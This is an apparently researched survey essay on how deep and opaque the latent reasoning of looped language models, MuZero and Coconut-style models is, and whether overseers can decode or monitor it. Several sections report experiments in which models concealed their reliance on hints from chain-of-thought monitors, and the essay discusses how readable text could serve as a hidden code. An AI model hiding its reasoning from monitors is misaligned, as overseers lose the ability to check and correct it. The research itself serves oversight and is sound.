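Developers can save memory by sharing cached vectors between loops. In the shared cache described in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), each loop overwrites the previous loop's vectors, so the first loop at a new token reads what earlier tokens produced in their last loop. A path of computation can therefore run through all the loops at one token, enter the first loop at the next token, and run through all the loops again. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

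By the layer count used above, each further token adds $(r-1)L$ layers, for a total of

$$\big(n(r-1) + 1\big)L$$

With 48 layers and four loops, this path is 14,448 layers long after 100 tokens, about three times as long as for 100 continuous thoughts. The model still writes a token at every step, but the reasoning no longer has to pass through it. Ouro saves memory by keeping only the last loop's vectors while it writes its answer, and by this calculation that creates such a path.

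A model may not have learned to use every path available to it, and Ouro was not trained to reason across tokens this way. But developers have begun to train for sharing, as in *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026). A statement about a model's depth is therefore informative only if it covers the whole answer and not just one token. This applies to the statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

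### MuZero's depth

The following calculation applies the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to MuZero's equations. Neither paper makes it. Write $H$, $G$ and $F$ for the depths of the representation, dynamics and prediction networks. To value a position $d$ imagined moves ahead, MuZero encodes the observation once, applies the dynamics network $d$ times and then applies the prediction network:

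$$H + dG + F$$

If MuZero's representation and dynamics networks each have 16 blocks of layers, the size mentioned earlier for Go, evaluating a position ten moves ahead takes $16 + 10 \times 16 = 176$ blocks in sequence, plus the prediction network. AlphaZero gets an exact board from the rules at every node, so evaluating a board takes only the 20 blocks of AlphaZero's network, however far the board is from the root. MuZero's depth grows with the number of moves it looks ahead, much as Coconut's grows with the number of thoughts.

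People can also read the actions and values in the search tree. Marking them as readable doesn't shorten the path to a position, because the latent state passes from one step to the next without going through either.

It does make a difference to the search as a whole. The value found in one simulation affects which action the next simulation tries, so the simulations form a chain of their own. If the actions and values are readable, they break that chain after every simulation, and the longest opaque path is the one to the deepest position. If they aren't, a path can run through all $N$ simulations, each of which adds one use of the dynamics network and one of the prediction network:

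$$H + F + N(G + F)$$

With 800 simulations, the representation and dynamics networks alone account for $16 + 800 \times 16 = 12{,}816$ blocks.

Whether the actions and values count as readable depends on the question. They show which push the search rates highest and how much reward it predicts, but not whether somebody's foot is under the box. The smaller figure seems fair for questions about reward, but the larger one applies to anything the reward leaves out, because the tree then has no readable step. Under the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, neither actions nor values would count, because MuZero didn't learn them by imitating people. But that rule is for language models, and they recommend leaving specialised systems out of the accounting.

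### Why a side decoder leaves the depth unchanged

If we attached a decoder to every state in MuZero's tree, the depth of a position would still be $H + dG + F$, because the model computes each next state from the previous state and never uses the decoded picture. The side decoders of Dreamer and PLaT don't shorten the path between latent states either.

Now put the picture in the path. Suppose the planner decodes each predicted state into an image, discards the state, and encodes the image again before the next step. With $K$ for the depth of the decoder, the distance from one image to the next is

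$$H + G + K$$

and it no longer depends on $d$. The overseer can stop the rollout at any image and know that everything later will be computed from what the image contains.

This works only if no information bypasses the image. Ebert and colleagues' video model passes a hidden state along with its frames, so its longest opaque path still grows with the length of the rollout. A language model that alternates between words and continuous thoughts has the same problem if later positions can attend to the earlier thoughts. A path can then go through one run of thoughts, skip the words after it and continue into the next run, so its depth depends on the total number of thoughts, not on the longest run between words.

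A bottleneck must also discard any information people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a developer who adds two networks to a latent-reasoning model. At each step, one turns the hidden vector into a long passage of text, and the other turns the text back into the vector. If the passage is long enough to restore the vector almost perfectly, the model computes what it would have computed without the text, and the words may be only a code. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the text as opaque. Their ban on backpropagating through readable steps would also cover predicted images, since training could hide information in the pixels.

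A real bottleneck might reduce HybridAgent's accuracy only slightly, since it lost only one or two points on MATH500 when Zou and colleagues replaced its latent vectors with the nearest tokens. Coconut was never trained to match its thoughts to words, so forcing them into words might reduce its accuracy far more.

A good enough side decoder might make the latent state itself readable. The question-answering test of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for this. They treat Coconut's thoughts as opaque for their calculation, but say it is unclear whether they are, since researchers may be able to translate them into tokens. If a decoder displayed everything that later steps use, we could reasonably mark each state as readable, and the depth would fall to a single step even though the circuit was unchanged. That judgement requires evidence that the decoder leaves nothing important out, whereas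 with a bottleneck, anything left out can't affect the next step.

### Room to hide is not hidden reasoning

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much sequential reasoning a system could do between readable points, not a measure of how much it actually does. A model with a high limit may still write out its reasoning, and even a model with a low limit may leave its reasoning out of its text on any task that fits into a single pass.

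In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested whether adding loops makes a model's reasons harder to find. They ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. In five of the tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the written reasoning disclosed any reliance on the guess. In the hardest tests, the prompt told the model to conceal that reliance.

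| Task, with instructions to conceal the guess | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

These scores are from the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Doubling the loops doubled its depth, and the monitor caught much less. On the other five tasks, the scores stayed about the same or showed no consistent decline. The drops don't seem to result from the models getting worse at the tasks, since changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in accuracy. But Ouro normally runs four loops, so a model trained with eight might behave differently. The team also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were less monitorable in general, though differences in training data and methods make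 that comparison noisy.

Depth can also rise without giving a model more room to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, repeatedly rescales a grid of 16 numbers twice in every layer. Redwood Research counts that this adds $100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$ gates to the model's depth, more than anything else in the model. These operations have no learned parameters and couldn't carry out a plan, and Redwood calls the result a flaw in its definition of depth.

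The opposite error is harder to correct. If reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule would not change. They accept this so that developers can calculate the depth before training, when it is still possible to choose a different architecture. Developers can find out whether the text remains informative only by testing the trained model.

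## Can MuZero's imagined states be turned back into observations?

A decoder attached to MuZero's search could show the overseer where the box ends up and what it hits, if the latent states contain that information. Researchers have tested this in games and simple control tasks with two kinds of experiment. The two are easy to confuse because both turn latent states into pictures.

In joint training, the decoder learns alongside MuZero, and its mistakes count towards MuZero's own loss. Guei and colleagues, who ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, used

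$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^d\big(o_{t+k},\, \hat o_{t+k}^{\,k}\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^c\big(s_{t+k},\, s_{t+k}^{\,k}\big)$$

The first new term compares the decoder's picture after $k$ imagined steps, $\hat o^{\,k}$, with the real observation $o$. The second, the consistency loss, compares the imagined state $s^{k}$ with the state that MuZero computes from that observation. The constants $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ weight the two terms. Backpropagation runs through the decoder into MuZero's own networks, so the latent states change to hold what the decoder needs. If the camera showed a foot beside the mark, this training would push the robot's states to record the foot even if no reward depended on it. Decoding the foot from those states therefore wouldn't show whether an ordinary MuZero records it.

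To find out what MuZero's latent states contain, researchers have to finish training MuZero, freeze its weights, and then train a decoder. Because training the decoder can't change the latent states, a foot in the decoded image means that the states already contained information about the foot, or at least about something that usually goes with one.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained decoders jointly with the agent in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, as did de Vries and colleagues in part of their work. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) froze the agent before training a decoder in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

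### What a frozen agent's states contain

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns each Atari game from about two hours of play. One of their changes was a consistency loss. To see its effect, they froze one agent trained with the loss and one trained without it, and fitted a decoder to each.

The decoders reconstructed the present screen well for both agents, one trained with the consistency loss and one without. The agent without it had learned only from rewards, values and policies, so this is the best evidence that MuZero's states keep more information than they have to. From states imagined one to five steps ahead, the decoders could recover the basic picture only for the agent trained with the consistency loss.

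Ye and colleagues conclude that without this loss, the dynamics function produces states that are distributed differently from the encoded ones. The failed pictures don't show that the imagined states had lost the information, because the decoder was trained on encoded states and the dynamics function may represent the same information in another format. A second decoder, trained on imagined states paired with the screens that actually followed, could show which explanation is right.

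The consistency loss also raised EfficientZero's mean score over 26 games from 88% of the human level to 194%. So when data is scarce, the same change can make a planner stronger and make its imagined states easier to decode into observations.

### A latent space arranged by value

De Vries and colleagues inspected latent states without a decoder by plotting them, which was possible because their agents' states had only four numbers each. They projected the states into three dimensions and coloured each by its value. Before training, the states for different situations nearly coincided. During training they spread out, with low-value states on one side and high-value states on the other.

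The car in their valley task must swing back and forth to gather speed. Two situations with almost the same position and speed can have very different values if the car gets over the top from one and rolls back from the other. De Vries and colleagues found that the network placed such situations far apart, because the car can't get directly from one to the other. Distance in the latent space therefore reflects how the task is going more than how similar two scenes look.

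The imagined states were useful even though they passed through a different region of this space from the encoded ones. The team "blindfolded" the agents by showing them a real observation only every so many steps, so they had to act on imagined states in between. All of the agents still solved the task with gaps of ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent, trained with a consistency loss, managed 200 steps without a new observation, but the team ran each setting only once. An imagined state can evidently support good decisions even when it lies outside the region of encoded states to which a decoder was fitted.

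A consistency loss brought the two paths closer together, and a jointly trained decoder did so to a lesser degree. Both also sped up learning on the valley task, but neither helped on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward at every step.

### Reading Go boards and Atari screens

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games, 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their networks had two or three blocks of layers, compared with 16 in DeepMind's. For the board games, they set the decoder weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 and left out the consistency loss. Atari screens are harder to reconstruct, so for those games they raised $\lambda_d$ to 25 and set the consistency weight $\lambda_c$ to 1.

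Each agent's baseline differed from it only in having no decoder. The Atari baselines kept the consistency loss, so the comparison isolates the decoder's effect. The board-game figures are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, with the baseline set at 1,000. The Atari figures are average scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
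| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight. It is probably due more to luck in training than to the decoder, because when the team tried other values of $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$, the Go agents' ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear pattern.

Hamrick and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion on five other tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Adding a joint decoder hardly changed final performance, but performance began to improve sooner in every task but one. The decoder also helped a weakened version of MuZero that used search only to compute its training targets. On Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, this version earned some reward only with the decoder. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the decoder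 makes the learned model more accurate.

Recent results from other world models are mixed on whether training with a decoder helps. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a robot's policy improved more when its world model had trained with a decoder. It also notes that *LeWorldModel* (Maes et al., 2026) found better planning without one. The proposed explanation is that planning benefits from compact states, while a policy benefits from extra detail, but neither result tests this.

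The quality of the pictures in Guei and colleagues' experiment varied by game.

| Game | Decoded from the present state | Decoded from imagined states |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurry by step 20 |
| Gomoku | Mostly accurate, some blurry stones | Clear for a few steps, blurry by step 20 |
| Breakout | Outlines right, ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score can blur |
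| Ms. Pacman | Maze right, moving figures unclear | Ms. Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | Ball visible but blurry | Ball and score can blur |

The team also had MuZero imagine whole games from the opening position and the real moves, then compared the decoded boards or screens with the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded games stayed close to the real ones throughout, despite some wrong stones. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones when MuZero imagined only five steps, the number used in training, but not when it imagined the whole game. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, though, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps.

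Errors were generally larger for situations from the start of training, which the finished agent no longer met in its own play. Stones appeared in the wrong places, and some bricks and ghosts vanished. This is a problem for using a decoder as a safety check, which would also have to work in unfamiliar situations, such as a person on a normally empty warehouse floor.

In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when the training weight $\lambda_d$ was 15 or below and much better when it was 25 or above. The consistency loss made them clearer still. In Go, weights below 1 were enough for clear boards, apart from a few misplaced stones in a ko, a position where the players could keep recapturing forever if the rules allowed it. Very large weights sometimes made training unstable, so the team limited the size of the decoder's updates in the Atari games.

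Guei and colleagues point out that their imagined Atari states decode much better than those of Ye and colleagues, possibly because they used a much higher decoder weight. But Ye and colleagues froze the agent, so their decoder couldn't have changed its states at any weight. They measured how well the existing states could be decoded, whereas Guei and colleagues measured how well MuZero's states can be decoded when it is also trained for that purpose.

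### What a blurred picture can mean

The ball was missing from the Breakout pictures, possibly because the latent state doesn't encode it or because the decoder is too weak to draw it. For an imagined state, the vector may also be unlike any that the decoder was trained on.

A weak decoder is the most likely explanation in this case. The ball was missing even from pictures of the present state, so errors in imagining future states can't explain its absence. An agent that averages over 350 points must also track the ball somehow to hit it. The ball covers only a few of the picture's 27,648 numbers, so leaving it out barely changes the decoder's loss. The same reasoning applies to the foot, which would be a small part of the camera image.

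Several teams have since worked on separating the three causes, mostly in LeWorldModel and similar planners. LeWorldModel has no decoder either. It differs from MuZero in learning to predict the encoding of the next image, without any reward. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, fitted a decoder to a frozen LeWorldModel so that it output physical quantities, such as the position of a block, instead of a picture. They then used the decoder twice. With $D$ for the decoder, $x$ for the true physical state, $z$ for the encoding of the real next image and $\hat z$ for the model's prediction of it, they computed

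$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z), x\big) \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z), x\big) \qquad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$$

where $d$ is a squared error. $E_{\text{repr}}$ measures how badly the decoder reads a real observation, and $E_{\text{excess}}$ measures how much worse it does on an imagined one. If the prediction were perfect, $E_{\text{excess}}$ would be zero however poor the decoder was. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, $E_{\text{excess}}$ made up only 0.3% of $E_{\text{pred}}$. Someone who looked at $E_{\text{pred}}$ alone would have blamed the predictions for an error that was there before the model predicted anything.

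Cheung and He also measured the distance between $\hat z$ and $z$ directly, to check whether the decoder was failing only because imagined states were unfamiliar to it. Across 15 versions of one model, average distance and average $E_{\text{excess}}$ had a correlation of 0.85. For individual steps in the same task, the correlation was close to zero. The decoder was thus a fair guide to which version predicted better overall, but not to how far off any single imagined state was, which an overseer checking one planned push would need to know.

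Another check is to test the decoder on real frames it hasn't seen. *LePlanner* (2026) describes decoders for two simulated tasks, fitted after the world model was trained and used only for inspection. One reproduced new frames almost perfectly, so errors in its pictures of imagined plans could be evidence of flaws in the world model. The other did only 3.7 times better than a decoder that always drew the average frame. It could show roughly where the objects were, but blur in its pictures was not evidence about the world model.

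*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that pictures decoded from a frozen LeWorldModel's encodings of real future images were very accurate, and that those decoded from its predictions were only moderately worse. The *LeWorldModel* paper shows that the states become easier to decode during training, although no part of the loss rewards this. The model is trained to make its predictions match encodings, much as a consistency loss does, so these results agree with those of Ye and colleagues but provide little evidence about plain MuZero. Even so, Maes and colleagues could not reliably decode a block's orientation, in their own model or in two others.

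A sharp decoded picture can also mislead. *Valdi* (2026) describes training each decoder on data from its own model's play, so that it is fitted to that model's states. This helps, but the decoder is trained to reproduce real frames from encodings of real scenes, so it may turn a faulty imagined state into a clean picture of an ordinary scene. This risk is inferred from the training method, and testing for it would require comparing decoded predictions with what actually happens next.

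### How accurate are the predicted rewards?

MuZero's training never asked for accurate pictures, so it is fairer to judge the model by the numbers it was trained to predict. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, did this for CartPole, Breakout and a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, without chance events. They trained 20 to 30 agents per task. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted rewards that the model predicts, $\hat r$, with those the real environment gives:

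$$\text{error} = \left|\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\, \hat r_t^{\,k} \;\right|$$

Even for the policy that produced the training data, the error was close to zero only over short sequences and grew steadily with $h$. MuZero's loss is meant to produce value equivalence, but the trained models didn't fully achieve it.

The error was larger for other behaviour. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of four actions (eight in CartPole) and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the worse the prediction. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the errors were large in CartPole and Lunar Lander. If a model's estimates don't show that a better policy is better, searching longer with that model won't find it.

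To test the model on its own, the team removed the two networks that normally help the search. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model and gave every action the same initial probability. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in CartPole, but far less well than the same search with the real environment's rules. With the policy network restored, search modestly improved on that network's own choices in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but never beat them in Breakout.

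An overseer may want to know what the model predicts for actions the robot seldom takes, such as backing away from the mark or waiting for the person to leave. Based on these results, the model's predictions are least reliable for such actions. A decoder would turn the unreliable states into pictures without making them more accurate.

### Why MuZero plays well anyway

Guei and colleagues decoded a whole search tree from a game of Gomoku. The decoder produced clear boards for legal positions and blurry ones for impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or a move made after the game was over. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. The team then extended 500 finished games with imagined moves and found that the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, so the latent state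 had kept the result even after the decoded board became unreadable.

The averaging in MuZero's search also reduces the effect of errors. If the true value of action $i$ is $\mu_i$ and the estimate in simulation $t$ is off by $\delta_{i,t}$, the average after $n_i$ simulations is

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

Errors in imagined values can cancel when averaged, as $+0.3$, $-0.2$, $+0.1$ and $-0.2$ do. In Go, the error of a single imagined value grew with the number of steps, but the error of an average over 15 or 30 steps was much smaller, because some values were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended in one direction, though they stayed within bounds. Guei and colleagues show that the search still settles on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero. They base this condition on their measurements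 and don't prove that it holds. Pong doesn't meet it, though an error that raises every action's value equally would leave the actions' ranking unchanged.

He and colleagues found a second safeguard. The model is most accurate for the actions that the policy network favours in the search. In CartPole, the simulated sequences had smaller errors with the policy network's guidance than without it.

Both safeguards have limits. Guei and colleagues' agents kept getting stronger with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, but their scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran for thousands of simulations, possibly because errors from deep in the tree had begun to outweigh the benefit of more search.

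In many tasks, good play hardly depends on search after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched off search in trained agents and measured how much of their improvement over an untrained agent remained. The median across eight tasks was 90% of the improvement, but in 9 × 9 Go only 56% remained.

Good play is therefore weak evidence that the imagined states are accurate, and Cheung and He's experiments with LeWorldModel support this. In a block-pushing task, one extra round of training cut the prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94%. Over the next four rounds, the error kept falling but success stayed flat. In a navigation task, extra training removed 93% of the error with no detectable gain in planning. A developer who judges a model only by how well it plans would have no reason to continue training, even though the overseer would benefit from more accurate predictions.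 The overseer also can't average out errors as the search does. Opposite errors in value cancel in the search, but if one picture puts the foot too far left and another puts it too far right, both are wrong about whether the box will hit it.

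## Can latent reasoning in language models be read or monitored?

Researchers had to train decoders to see anything in MuZero's latent states. For a continuous thought $h$, Coconut's own output matrix $W$ gives

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh),$$

the probabilities from which the model would have picked its next word if it had been writing. Researchers call this vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought on a maths problem often projected to numbers that the calculation needed. A word list of this kind doesn't show that the model goes on to use those numbers, and it may leave out whatever an overseer most wants to know.

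### Several branches at once?

The claim that Coconut performs a breadth-first search on ProsQA, the harder set of logic puzzles, rests on the less direct method described earlier. Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and treated the probabilities of the categories it might name next as its estimates of how promising each category was.

Across the test set, the top candidate had clearly less probability than the top three combined after one thought, and the gap narrowed after two. The probabilities were also more accurate for categories near the end of a path, where there is less left to explore. Hao and colleagues conclude that Coconut keeps several paths open and drops the bad ones as it nears the answer.

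Spread-out probabilities are weak evidence that a vector holds several reasoning paths at once. Every language model spreads its probability over several possible next words, even when it reasons in writing and is about to commit to one of them. A vector that gives the leading category a probability of 0.33 might hold several half-explored paths or a single uncertain guess. Interrupting the model also shows only what it would write after the thought, not how it would use the thought if it kept reasoning in vectors.

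Li and colleagues looked for rival answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They ran Coconut and CODI models several times on each question, with some randomness, and kept the questions on which the same model gave both answers. At each of six latent steps, they estimated the probability of each answer and recorded the smaller one:

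$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

A high score is supposed to mean that both answers are still possible. When Li and colleagues used the model's output probabilities, the scores were low from the start, so the output strongly favoured one answer almost immediately. They also used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the latent state. These scores stayed much higher and dropped only at the last step. Li and colleagues infer that the latent states keep the alternative available after the output has begun to favour one answer.

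A simpler explanation is that some of the apparent competition between answers could be the probe's uncertainty and not the model's. A probe that had learned nothing would give each answer a probability of 0.5, which produces the highest possible score.

### Does the answer depend on the thoughts?

If Coconut uses its thoughts to search, removing them should change its answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* with Coconut and CODI versions of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and of Llama-3.2-1B. Each model normally had six thoughts. The researchers inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six.

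One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples asks how much water a man fetches with 5 pails in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, at 5 litres a pail. With one thought or none, the model answered 85. It answered 55, which is correct, after two thoughts, 165 after three, and 55 again from the fourth onwards. It needed four of its six thoughts, or 67%, before its answer stopped changing. The table gives the averages. For models that reason in writing, the researchers removed whole written steps instead.

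| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, maths (GSM8K) | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, ProntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, maths (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, ProntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. They might still search while they read the question, or when they are allowed to use their thoughts, but they don't need the thoughts to do well. This is a serious problem for the breadth-first interpretation, because Hao and colleagues based it on ProsQA, one of these puzzle sets.

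Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in vectors, depending on a marker in the prompt. This removes differences in training data between the three ways of answering. On ProsQA, the Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 94.2% whether it reasoned in vectors or answered immediately. Reasoning in vectors gave it no advantage in maths either. It scored 22.1% that way, 22.4% when answering immediately and 41.3% when reasoning in writing.

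The maths result may be partly due to the combined training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut on its own, it solved 33.1% of the maths problems, so a model that is also trained to answer immediately may learn to rely less on its thoughts. The results for CODI are inconsistent too. Its thoughts raised the GPT-2 version's maths score from 27.8% to 33.7%, but lowered the Llama version's from 36.1% to 33.7%. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the combined training in 2025, had measured a gain of about five points for the Llama version.

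Instead of cutting the series of thoughts short, Li and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with a vector of zeros and let the model recompute everything after it. With $\tilde y_i^{(t)}$ for the answer to question $i$ after they zeroed step $t$, and $y_i$ for the original answer, the flip rate is the share of answers that changed:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde y_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

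Several models had flip rates of 10% to 20% or more on GSM8K, while rates on multiple-choice commonsense questions mostly stayed below 10%. In several cases, a middle step mattered most. Coconut's answers generally flipped more often than CODI's, and answers from larger base models, up to 4 billion parameters, flipped less often.

A vector of zeros never occurs in normal use, so part of the effect could come from the unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues checked this on one CODI model by substituting average thoughts and random noise for the zeros, and the same steps stood out. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a thought was unimportant, because another thought may contain the same information. Such redundancy is plausible because they had found that a step often influences later steps directly, skipping the ones in between.

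They also stopped the reasoning early and counted how many problems each model had answered correctly at any point so far. The count soon levelled off on commonsense questions but often kept rising to the sixth step in maths. This agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that models use the thoughts more in maths. However, the measure is generous, because a problem still counts if the model later changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

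### Recovering the arithmetic

Since the thoughts seemed to matter only in maths, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them only on maths problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus will take her. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the first thought's projection included 3 and 10, and the second's top token was 30. The fourth's projection included 5 and 8, and the fifth's top token was 40. After the sixth thought, the top output token was 70.

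To look for such traces automatically, they wrote a program that works backwards from the correct answer. It searches the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought for numbers at earlier positions that produce the answer, then for the numbers that produce those, until it has found every step or failed. A solution counts as recovered only if all its steps appear in a possible order. The program ignores symbols such as "+" and "×" because they rarely appear in the projections.

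For problems that Coconut's GPT-2 version answered correctly, the program recovered the standard solution 54% of the time. The figure rose to 65% when other valid solutions also counted, and to 93% when the program could take starting numbers from the question. Using the question's numbers made far more difference for the Llama version of Coconut and both versions of CODI, because their thoughts mostly contained results and not the numbers that went into them. The recovery rate for these models was 8% to 17% without the question's numbers and 65% to 71% with them.

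With ten tokens at every position, the search might find some solutions by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same search for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. Even with five chances per problem, it found one only 2% to 8% of the time, which is clearly too rare for chance matches to explain the recovered arithmetic.

When the models answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In these cases, a wrong solution appeared more strongly in the projections. An overseer who read only the correct numbers would be misled about what the model would do.

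This search needs an answer key, which an overseer of a real task wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other program starts from the model's thoughts. It treats the highest-scoring whole number at each thought as the result of a step, then lists calculations that could have produced it. To test a candidate, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the thought's number changes as predicted. In the box problem from earlier, a thought whose top number is 18 might represent 6 × 3. If so, the number should change to 30 when the robot carries 5 boxes per trip instead of 3.

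The program makes three such changes for each step. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems for which the program verified a full solution in Coconut's GPT-2 version.

| Checks that each step had to pass | Problems with a verified solution |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 93% |
| At least two of three | 84% |
| All three | 67% |

This is stronger evidence than projection alone because it shows that the number in the thought changes with the question as the proposed step predicts. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

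Coconut's verified solutions fell by up to 49 points with the larger Llama model, while CODI's changed by no more than eight. Two base models are too few to tell whether size was the cause. The program could handle only 460 of the 1,319 test problems because each number had to be different and fit in one token.

Reading thoughts as single tokens is more limiting outside arithmetic. A thought can project to "40", but "the person will not have time to move" takes many tokens, and projection cannot assemble them. It also misses anything in the vector that doesn't correspond to a word. Even in arithmetic, some steps may not appear in the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Liang and Pan (2026), who found that CODI's thoughts lacked the intermediate results of longer calculations and that the model computed the final step only when it reached the answer.

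### Catching a model that used a hint

An overseer may not need to read the whole calculation. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect when a model relied on a hint. They added a sentence to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The hinted answer was always correct, because a model that repeated a wrong hint would nearly always be relying on it, which would have made the test too easy.

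Each model answered every question with and without the hint. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor was given only the run with the hint and had to decide whether the model had relied on it.

All four models came from Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one reasoned in writing, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in vectors. CODI has no written target for any single thought. SIM-CoT adds a side decoder, like PLaT's, to CODI and trains each thought so that the decoder can reconstruct the matching written step from it. Ferreira and colleagues call CODI's training weak supervision and SIM-CoT's strong supervision.

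The original CODI maths model solved 55.5% of problems without a hint, but only 30.7% when the question included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models to exploit hints, after which CODI solved 54.4% without a hint and 94.5% with one. This training gave them enough cases to study, but they point out that deliberately trained reliance on hints may look different from reliance that arises naturally.

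As monitors, they fine-tuned language models to read the visible output, with or without a translation of the thoughts into text. They also tried probes that read the monitored model's activations (the vectors in its layers) at the answer tokens. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

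In the table, "same" means new questions from the dataset used to train the monitor, and "other" means a different dataset of the same general kind. Ferreira and colleagues report the "other" scores and the average change from "same" to "other". The "same" scores here come from subtracting that change from the "other" scores, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model and what the monitor reads | Maths, same | Maths, other | Commonsense, same | Social questions, other |
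|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: answer and projected thoughts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: answer and projected thoughts | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: answer and decoded thoughts | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
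| SIM-CoT: activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

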